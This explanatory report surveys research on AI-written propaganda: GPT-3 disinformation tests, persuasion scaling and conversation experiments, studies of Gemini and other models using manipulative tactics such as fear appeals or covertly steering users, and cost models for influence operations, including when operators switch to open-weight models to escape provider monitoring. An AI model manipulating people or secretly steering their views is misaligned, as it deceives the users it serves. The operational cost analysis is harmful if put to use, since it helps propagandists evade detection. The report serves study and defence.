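GPT-3 did best with short texts. Given a handful of tweets, it could produce more in the same tone and with the same slant, almost without limit. In longer pieces, its paragraphs stopped following from one another. When the researchers gave it an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol, it produced a version titled "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". A reviewer whose article CSET reposted thought output of this kind was more a new and rather vague story on a similar theme than a rewrite.

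GPT-3 also had trouble imitating particular newspapers. The researchers gave it headlines from the New York Times, the Epoch Times and China's Global Times, then used their own classifier to check whether its stories matched each outlet's style. For the New York Times, the score was only 52% (unrelated to Brown and colleagues' figure). Fine-tuning the older GPT-2 on articles from the outlets worked much better. According to Lohn, in Breaking Defense, this took a small dataset and half an hour of training. Anyone could download GPT-2 by then and use the better method.

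Some of GPT-3's faults mattered less for propaganda than they would elsewhere. It tended to lose focus and drift towards extreme views, but extreme headlines gave the researchers better control over its output than neutral ones. To test seeding, they had it imitate QAnon, an American conspiracy theory spread through cryptic posts by a supposed government insider. Those posts consist largely of disconnected questions, so a model can be quite incoherent and still pass. The ability needed to pass as human depends on which humans the model is imitating, so a single threshold based on news articles would be too high for conspiracy posts and perhaps too low for long conversations.

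For the persuasion task, the researchers surveyed 1,171 Americans (Dunhill, 2021, *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*). GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers picked which ones to use. Respondents found them at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, rising to 70% when they already agreed. According to CSET, the share of people who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them. Breaking Defense, reporting on a talk by the researchers, gave a smaller effect, with readers 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions.

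Either figure would be large for five short messages, but a doubling can be modest in absolute terms. If opposition rises from 10% to 20%, for example, four in five people still don't oppose sanctions. Musser also acknowledged uncertainty about how long the effects last. And a comparison with a control group can't show uplift, which would require comparing GPT-3's messages with a paid human writer's.

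Some press coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. The Next Web (2021) objected that GPT-3 could not dupe anyone on its own, which is true and close to what CSET had concluded. In one test the model wrote about "Mayor Trump", and a person had to correct this before the researchers circulated the article to colleagues. Most of them then had difficulty telling whether a machine had written it. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the report's conclusion that no existing autonomous system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency. CSET still regarded its results as a low estimate, since a government would have more staff, more money and fewer scruples than a university research centre.

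### Why the measure saturates

Human accuracy on GPT-3's articles was already within 2 points of chance in 2020, so the same test could show almost no further improvement in later models. If a later model scores 51% or 50%, the difference might reflect real progress or sampling error. Brown and colleagues had roughly 2,000 judgements per model, from about 80 people judging 25 articles each. They would have needed about 40,000 per model to have an 80% chance of telling a true score of 51% from one of 52%, and a difference that small would hardly matter to a propagandist.

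People's accuracy at detecting machine-written text was not a very good way to rank models, even before it fell close to chance. Readers found the 760-million-parameter model easier to detect than the 350-million one. Their accuracy differed by only one percentage point between the 350-million and 6.7-billion models, although the second is nineteen times larger. A developer that flagged models when accuracy fell below 65% would have flagged the 350-million model and cleared the 760-million one.

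Brown and colleagues pointed out that scores can fall below 50% if a model's articles impress people more than human ones do. Even so, such scores wouldn't reliably measure writing quality. A score of 40% would mean that readers could tell the two apart but mislabeled them, which might reflect better writing by the model or only readers' mistaken idea of how machines write.

Researchers can make the task harder by using longer texts, trained judges or live conversations in which the reader asks the questions. They can also show a judge three months of posts from one persona, in which small inconsistencies could add up. They would learn more about current models from these tests, but scores from each new test cannot be compared with earlier ones, and a developer needs a series of comparable scores to forecast how its next model will perform.

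Even a test that leaves plenty of room for improvement measures only whether text passes for human work. Kreps and colleagues found that readers largely could not distinguish GPT-2's news from human news, and that reading it did little to change their views on policy. CSET's respondents did change their answers, possibly because they read arguments rather than news reports and many had no firm opinion on the question beforehand. Later experiments measured persuasion directly, and Stanford HAI (2024) found GPT-3's propaganda articles nearly as persuasive as real ones.

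Propaganda doesn't strictly need to pass as human work either. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain report that readers often spotted errors in a story and believed it anyway. They also suggest that an operator might produce so much noise that people stop listening, which doesn't require any particular article to convince anyone.

Readers' suspicions are an unreliable way for defenders to detect machine-written propaganda. In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) saw very little hope of detecting bots from what they write and recommended looking for accounts and networks that post too much. Account and network activity also gives some indication of reach, which a reading test cannot measure. Convincing articles may still draw little response, as most of LKM's did.

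## How persuasion and manipulation change from model to model

Persuasion experiments measure whether a message changes people's minds. Researchers recruit people, usually through a website that pays them to answer surveys, and randomly choose who receives a persuasive message. The rest form the control group. Because the groups are random, they should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a clear difference in their opinions afterwards must come from the message. For example, if everyone rates a policy from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and the average afterwards is 56 among people who read the message and 50 in the control group, the message had an effect of 6 percentage points.

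Other researchers count the share of people who agree with a statement. This also gives a result in percentage points, but the number can be very different. If a message moves every reader from 48 to 53 on the scale, the average rises by 5 points while the share in favour goes from 0% to 100%. The result also depends on the topic, since people change their minds more easily about things they have barely heard of. Most experiments measure opinions within minutes of the message, so researchers have to contact the same people weeks or months later to find out how long the effect lasts.

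### GPT-3 against real covert propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans to compare propaganda written by GPT-3 with propaganda from real campaigns. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three versions, and the researchers rejected outputs only for being too short or too long. Each participant read articles on two subjects and, as a control, gave opinions on the other four without reading anything about them.

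| What people read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two of the 18 that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive of three GPT-3 articles, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

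This comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than CSET's survey did, because the original articles show what propagandists had managed without a model. GPT-3 did slightly worse than the propagandists when it had no human help. A fluent English speaker could close most of the gap by improving the prompt or throwing out the failures. The 52.7% figure is less realistic, since the researchers used the survey results to identify the most persuasive articles, and an operator would have to guess which ones would work.

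The choice of topics also partly explains the effects of around 20 points. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and few participants are likely to have had a settled view on that.

### Larger models and single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether bigger models persuade better. They had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages, each about 150 to 250 words long, on ten American policy issues. The 25,982 participants each read a model's message, a message by a human researcher or nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale.

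Persuasion rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10). If a model with 7 billion parameters moves readers by 4 points, the formula predicts 6.9 points for 70 billion parameters, 9.8 for 700 billion and 12.7 for 7 trillion. The first gain of 2.9 points requires 63 billion extra parameters, the second 630 billion and the third 6.3 trillion.

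A curve like this has no sharp bend that would mark a natural capability threshold. If a developer sets the threshold at 10 points, the model with 700 billion parameters passes at 9.8 and one with 900 billion fails at 10.1. If people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 20 points, a survey would need around 60,000 readers per model to detect that difference reliably. The threshold might still be useful as an agreed line, even though models just above and just below it affect readers almost equally.

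Persuasiveness may also level off as models grow. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on the subject and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed at this persuaded almost nobody. Once the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, so further growth could not raise them. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human messages. If there is a natural threshold at all for persuasion by single messages, it is probably the point at which a model reliably writes coherent text on the assigned subject. Small open-weight models had passed that point by 2024.

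### Conversation and further training

Unlike a static message, a chatbot can answer the reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

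Model size had one of the weaker effects on persuasiveness among the several factors the experiments varied.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, with open-weight models | 2.32 |
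| The same software with commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The figure for computation also comes from a logarithmic relation, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure for parameters because computation also depends on how much text a model is trained on. The relation was clear among open-weight models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation. There was no clear relation among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, where the estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an uncertainty interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

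Further training explains much of this. OpenAI sold two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently the same size. The August version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March version by 11.76. (The 3.50 in the table comes from a direct comparison of the two.) GPT-4.5, a higher-numbered model probably trained with several times the computation, moved it by 10.51. A developer that tested GPT-4o in August and relied on the result in March would have missed an increase of more than a third. A version number is therefore a poor guide to persuasiveness, and a rule that requires new tests only when a company trains a new base model would not have caught this increase.

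Outsiders can do something similar to a model they have downloaded. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and this predictor chose one. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the relation in the table, gaining 3 points from size alone would take about 75 times more computation. A simpler method, fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most successful conversations, made no significant difference.

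Data is the obstacle for a propagandist. The predictor needs tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how much each one changed a real person's views, and a covert operation rarely learns how much it changed anyone's. Someone who obtained such a record could use it with any open-weight model.

Personalisation had a much smaller effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also their age, gender, ideology and party. No method of personalisation added more than one point. This may be because participants reveal the relevant information during the conversation anyway.

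The number of factual claims did matter. Telling the model to use evidence was more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values or any other strategy. Conditions that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but they also produced more errors. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use evidence. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

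False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but persuaded no better. The errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. This is a problem for anyone defending against disinformation, because a filter that removed every false statement would leave most of a persuasive conversation intact.

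### Models against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with people in conversation. The comparison helps show what a propagandist would gain by using a model instead of hiring people, which the evidence above does not. Relative to a control group, ordinary survey participants moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional charity canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The models averaged about 14. Debaters who then studied the AI's methods for eight hours did a little better, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

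The models' advantage came from volume. They replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also rated the models as more human under these limits.

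Influence operations that depend on personas have to limit how much and how fast their chatbots write. A chatbot posing as a retired teacher in Ohio would give itself away by answering a private message with 300 words of statistics in under a second. When it writes at a human pace and length, it persuades about as well as a very good debater, which is still probably much better than an unmotivated troll farm employee could do.

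The 14 points are higher than the 2025 average of 10.6 for the instruction to use evidence, but the two sets of experiments don't show how much of the difference came from newer models. The 2026 experiments covered only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. The best combination of methods in 2025 had already reached an estimated 15.9 points.

The persuasive effects fade over time. In 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

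In a test with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the signing rate for real petitions by 19.7 percentage points (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). The models' effects on attitudes showed no sign of correlating with their effects on behaviour. An operation that wants signatures or a crowd in the street could therefore benefit from a model that is unremarkable at changing opinions in tests.

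### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

These experiments count every change of mind, whether the model used evidence or scare tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured manipulation separately. They distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it). The team tested Gemini 3 Pro and included researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops the model.

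Nine studies with 10,101 participants covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United States (3,749 people), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). In the public policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting British police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

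Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The control group read cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In the "explicit steering" group, Gemini was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" group, it was given the goal but no tactics, and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information.

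Afterwards, the researchers recorded whether participants had moved much further in the direction they already leaned or had switched to the opposite view. They also gave participants the chance to commit in principle, such as by signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and to give up or risk part of a cash bonus. The petitions, charities and funds were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

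The results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no difference from the control group. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. On public policy, 174 people in the control group changed sides and 379 didn't, which gives odds of 0.46. With non-explicit steering, 232 changed sides and 276 didn't, which gives odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. In percentages, 31% changed sides after reading cards and 46% after talking to Gemini. Each cell below gives the ratio for explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second.

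| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Made a commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini had clearly larger effects than the cards on beliefs about policy and finance. Its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. On policy, it got more petition signatures but not clearly more donations. In finance, it got more money staked but not clearly more requests for advice. On health, explicit steering made people more likely to change sides, while non-explicit steering did worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

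In the health studies, 46% of the control group changed sides after reading cards that looked like customer reviews, so the results don't show that people hold firm opinions about supplements. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training. Every control group read one-sided material, so the ratios measure how much conversation adds to static propaganda, not how much the propaganda persuades on its own.

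Another language model measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate by checking every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without. Yet about 49% of people changed sides with explicit steering and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

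Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move in Gemini's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting. The automatic judge was also unreliable on difficult cases. It agreed with human raters on only 57% of the examples the researchers had selected for being hard, compared with 95% of clear ones.

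The pattern had exceptions. Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering at strengthening views in finance, and at both belief outcomes in health. So the frequency of manipulative tactics is sometimes associated with success, but not consistently enough to predict it. This limits what developers can learn from counting tactics, which software can do in a few hours without involving the public. A low count would show that a model rarely uses manipulative tactics, but the model could still be very good at changing people's minds.

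Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one country may not hold for another. That seems right, but they pooled the groups for these comparisons, so part of the difference may be that people in some places sign petitions more readily, regardless of who asks.

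### Rankings that change with the task

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, so they couldn't tell whether a model that manipulates more than others in one situation also does so in other situations. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on simulated tasks that included bargaining, selling a defective product and arguing the false side of a debate. They ranked the models on each of five tasks and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in the sales task.

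With only six models, any single correlation could be far off by chance, but a strong general tendency to manipulate would still have produced an average correlation well above zero. Some of the disagreement between rankings may also come from the scoring. The debate score measured efficacy, as how far the model shifted the beliefs of AI jurors, while the sales score measured propensity, as the share of answers that were misleading or false.

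General capability also seems to be an unreliable guide to how well a model persuades or manipulates. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's earlier experiments with people, summarised by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, more capable models were better at changing opinions on nine controversial topics. But when ten newer models tried to manipulate another AI model's vote, size was a poor predictor of success. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, with 36 billion parameters, succeeded 91.7% of the time, while Kimi K2, with a trillion, succeeded 71.4% of the time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest success rate, at 65.3%.

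GPT-5.2 was also last in a second test, which measured how far each model could shift another model's attitude. The two rankings correlated at about 0.47, so closely related tasks agree to some extent. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because a model may be unable to manipulate or its training may discourage it from doing so. Such training offers little protection once somebody undoes its effect by fine-tuning. The use of AI voters is another weakness, as it was in Anthropic's simulated campaigns. Liu and colleagues found the AI voters so compliant that they trained a model to resist persuasion, using records of how people resist it.

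### When nobody has to listen

The people in these experiments were paid to read the article or talk to the chatbot, whereas real audiences often scroll past. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters by building an AI assistant and recruiting 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some of these voters to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Another group used the normal assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

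The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. In a vote on the proposal, support would have shifted by an estimated 21 percentage points after the conversation and by 1 point after the covert persuasion, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of users had seen it mentioned, although the researchers had picked the topic because it fits into conversations about work and money. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60%, but the assistant still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

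The rarity of the covert arguments can't fully explain their small effect. Adjusting for the people who never received the argument roughly doubles the estimate, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words against 212, and appeared in the middle of something else. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect, and users whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities to make these arguments did not change their minds more. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

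Several features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers had not trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. Other features increased it. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and few Americans have strong views on basic income.

Velez and colleagues studied a company that secretly steers its own users. Most propagandists instead have to get strangers to reply, though they can raise their subject in the first line. Suppose an operation's chatbots write to a million people, 1% of them reply and stay for a full conversation, and each of those moves by 10 points. The average effect across the million is 0.1 points. A better model that moves people by 12 points raises this to 0.12, while an opening message that doubles the number of replies raises it to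 0.2. If 40% of the effect lasts a month, as with GPT-4o, the 0.1 shrinks to 0.04. That could still matter in a very close election, particularly if the 10,000 people who replied live where their votes could decide it.

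## When machine-written propaganda becomes cheaper than human work

A model that persuades no better than a paid writer is still useful to a propagandist if it costs less. A person usually has to check the model's posts and discard some, so the saving depends on how often the posts are usable and how quickly the person can tell. One can use these quantities to calculate a definite break-even point for each operation, which is how reliable the model must be before it saves money. Persuasion scores offer no such obvious threshold because they rise smoothly.

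### The price of a usable post

Goldstein and colleagues set out the calculation for an operation that produces short posts. Let w be the hourly wage, Lh the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and Lr the number of machine-written drafts a person can review in an hour. The model costs c per draft, and a share p of its drafts are usable.

A post written by hand costs w/Lh. With a model, each draft costs c to generate and w/Lr to review. The operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post, so each usable post costs (c + w/Lr)/p.

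Suppose, using invented figures, that w is $10, Lh is 10, Lr is 100, p is 25% and c is $0.002. A handwritten post costs $1.00. A draft costs 0.2 cents to generate and 10 cents to review, and the operator needs four drafts on average to get one usable post, so a usable post costs about $0.41. The operator saves 59% despite discarding three quarters of the drafts. The two methods cost the same when p is 0.102/1.00, or about 10%.

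When c is small enough to ignore, the wage cancels out and the model is cheaper if Lr/Lh is greater than 1/p. In the example, a person can review ten drafts in the time it takes to write one post, so the model breaks even when one draft in ten is usable. If a person could review only five, one draft in five would have to be usable. This break-even share is the same for an expensive public relations firm and a badly paid troll farm, although the firm saves more money per post.

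The ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed varies by task. A reviewer can judge a tweet at a glance, but checking a long article might take a third as long as writing it, in which case more than a third of the drafts would have to be usable for the model to save money. The same model can therefore be cheaper than human writers for tweets but more expensive for articles. An operator can also raise p, the share of usable drafts, by editing weak drafts instead of rejecting them, but this slows down reviewing.

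### When checking stops paying

Once a model is reliable, paying the reviewer accounts for nearly all the cost. In the example, raising p from 25% to 99% cuts the cost of a usable post from 41 cents to about 10 cents. Publishing everything unread would cut it to 0.2 cents. With $10,000, the operator could afford 10,000 handwritten posts, about 97,000 reviewed ones, or 5 million unreviewed ones.

Without review, the operator would also publish the bad posts. If each bad post does the operation B dollars of damage, publishing a draft unread costs (1 − p)B on average, while reviewing it costs w/Lr. The operator therefore saves money by dropping review when (1 − p)B is less than w/Lr. If review costs 10 cents per draft, B must be under $10 when p is 99%, under $100 when p is 99.9%, and under $1,000 when p is 99.99%. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that reviewers catch every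 bad post. If reviewers miss some, review is worth less and the operator can drop it at a lower p.

This calculation shows why OpenAI's 99% bot might suit a spammer but not a state agency. A spammer may lose only an account over a garbled post. Most platforms require a code sent by text message to open an account, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives an average price of $0.26 for getting a fake American account past this check. If a bad post costs the spammer $0.26, dropping review saves money once p is above about 62%.

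Suppose an agency has spent an hour a day for three months building a persona, at $10 an hour. Losing the persona would cost $900, so if every bad post exposes it, dropping review saves money only when fewer than one post in 9,000 is bad. If only one bad post in a hundred exposes it, the average damage per bad post is $9, and 99% reliability is just enough. The model would have to be more reliable if bad posts exposed other accounts too.

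Low wages make it worthwhile to keep reviewers for longer. At $2 an hour, reviewing a draft costs 2 cents. If the model is 99% reliable, the operator should stop reviewing only if a bad post does less than $2 of damage.

### Musser's estimates from 2023

Participants in a 2020 workshop disagreed about whether human labour might still be cheaper than a model. Micah Musser, one of the CSET researchers who had tested GPT-3, tried to compare the costs using real figures in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). He set a range for each quantity in the calculation and drew 10,000 random combinations of values from those ranges.

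| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41–$9.53 | Russian job advertisements and press reports |
| Posts written per hour | 5–25 | The same reports |
| Reviewing speed divided by writing speed | 2–10 | Studies of programmers using AI tools |
| Model cost per post | $0.0006–$0.024 | Prices at OpenAI and Cohere, with an allowance for running one's own model |
| Cost of being caught by the model's owner | 0.5–2 hours' wages | Musser's assumption |

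The highest wage comes from advertisements that the Internet Research Agency posted in 2014 and 2015. The lowest comes from a reporter for the Saint Petersburg publication *Fontanka*, who was offered a job in 2022 at Cyber Front Z, an apparently related operation. Staff there had to write 200 comments per shift, whereas an older report on the Internet Research Agency implied only five or six tweets an hour. Given these ranges, a human-written post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

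On average, a model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its output was usable, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. This is higher than the 10% in the example above mainly because Musser's reviewers work six times as fast as writers on average, while the example used ten times. That ratio also causes most of the uncertainty in the result, and the estimate of it is based on people checking computer code. Checking whether a tweet sounds right is probably quicker, which would make the true break-even share lower.

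If 75% of the output was usable, the model reduced writing costs by about two thirds and saved around $3 million over 10 million tweets, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of this size exist. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's published files on accounts it had removed that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and those linked to Turkey 15 million. However, many of the Saudi tweets were automated quotations from the Quran, so a model would not have saved any writing costs on them.

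Savings also matter more to some operators than to others. A firm that runs propaganda for clients can keep the savings as profit, while a government department whose budget depends on its number of staff may have no reason to replace them. Musser doubted that propagandists always look for the cheapest method, since Russian operations made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology existed. Easier tools may lead operators to adopt language models when better or cheaper models would not.

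### Monitored models and open-weight ones

A company that hosts its own model can raise a propagandist's costs by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Suppose that 90% of the model's drafts are usable and that the propagandist loses an hour's work, worth $10, each time the company closes an account. Without monitoring, a usable post costs about 11 cents at the wage and reviewing speed used earlier. A 1% chance of detection per draft adds an expected 10 cents per draft, which raises the cost of a usable post to about 22 cents. Writing a post by hand costs $1.00, so using the model remains cheaper until the chance of detection reaches about 8% per draft.

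The operator could also use an unmonitored open-weight model, with 81% of its drafts usable. A usable post would then cost 12.6 cents, only 1.3 cents more than with the hosted model when it is unmonitored. The operator will switch to the open-weight model once the chance of detection on the hosted model exceeds about 0.11% per draft, or one draft in 880. Improving detection beyond that point doesn't raise the operator's costs any further. Without the open-weight alternative, monitoring could have added up to 89 cents per post.

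Musser found the same pattern. When the only alternative was writing by hand, a propagandist would give up a hosted model with 75% usable output once the chance of detection reached about 4% per output. When an open-weight model that performed 90% as well was available, a chance of roughly 0.2% was enough to make the propagandist switch, and monitoring added less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets. Elsewhere Musser puts the added cost at $740,000 when 75% of the hosted model's output and 70% of the open-weight model's output is usable. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which gives about $100,000 at average values.

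Open-weight models also have set-up costs. Musser assumed that $600 of fine-tuning would produce a model with 85% usable output, as good as the hosted one. With a 0.1% detection rate on the hosted model, the fine-tuned one became cheaper after about 130,000 posts. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, to raise usable output from 85% to 100%, only paid off after about 410 million posts. According to one estimate, the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but at least some of the work is spread among many officials, none of whom would save enough to justify paying for a model. Musser therefore thought states had little economic reason to train their own models for propaganda.

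In a companion article for CSET, Musser expected some propagandists, especially in small or decentralised campaigns, to keep using hosted models even if they knew they were being monitored. The nine operations that Anthropic caught using Claude are consistent with this, although Anthropic would not have seen any that had moved to open-weight models. Besides taking up propagandists' time, monitoring lets a company tell the platforms and the public about the operations it detects.

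### Prices and reliability in 2026

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one. Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. At the time, GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output, or about 0.24 cents per post. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.50 for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also charges for the instructions given to the model, at a lower rate. With 500 tokens of instructions, a 40-token post costs about 0.7 cents with Astra and 0.007 cents with Luna, so a million posts would cost about $7,000 with Astra and $70 with Luna. Models that reason at length before they answer cost more because they use more tokens.

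Prices for cheaper language models are still falling. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens, while cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies. Luna's successor costs less than half as much.

The model's price makes little difference while a person reviews every draft. In the first example, a usable post would cost 40 cents with Luna and 43 cents with Astra, and review accounts for 40 cents of either total. Astra would be worth its higher price if it raised the usable share from 25% to just 27%. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model of legitimate security work, also finds that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter more than the model's price, and that full automation is often not the cheapest option. Model prices start to matter once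 an operator stops reviewing drafts, because a post then costs a hundred times as much with Astra as with Luna.

The usable share is harder to update because it depends on the task and on what the operator will accept. GPT-3 already kept to the point in 16 of 18 propaganda articles (89%). By that loose standard, models passed Musser's break-even range years ago, at least in languages they handle well. Refusals also count as unusable output, so a hosted model's usable share may be near zero when the operator openly describes a propaganda campaign, but high when the operator presents the same work as ordinary editing.

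It is less certain that models are reliable enough to run without review, but some operators seem to have stopped checking carefully anyway. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found leaked prompts and repetitive text in articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that publishes through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. In 2023, Musser noted that networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message. An attentive reviewer would have caught either mistake. If these operators deliberately skipped careful review, they must have thought that a bad post did them little damage.

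*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models that run on consumer hardware and found that they kept to an assigned persona very consistently. It concludes that fully automated production of influence content is already feasible, but suggests that defenders could use this consistency to detect the accounts. A post that reads well can therefore still damage the operation, so it is hard for the operator to know what share of the output is usable.

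### Costs outside the calculation

The calculation covers only the writing. Musser acknowledged that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If accounts and distribution add $2 to the cost of each post, the total is $3.00 by hand and $2.41 with the model in the first example. The model is still cheaper and the break-even share is still about 10%, but the operator saves 20% instead of 59%.

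Account prices vary widely by country. University of Cambridge researchers found that verifying an account cost an average of $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo identification. The cheapest offers are not always good value, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. At a 21% success rate, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per working account. If the platform removes the account after ten posts, that adds 12 cents to the cost of each post, more than the 10 cents for reviewing a draft. In its 2024 test of bought engagement, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found that most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts, while X removed half of those identified.

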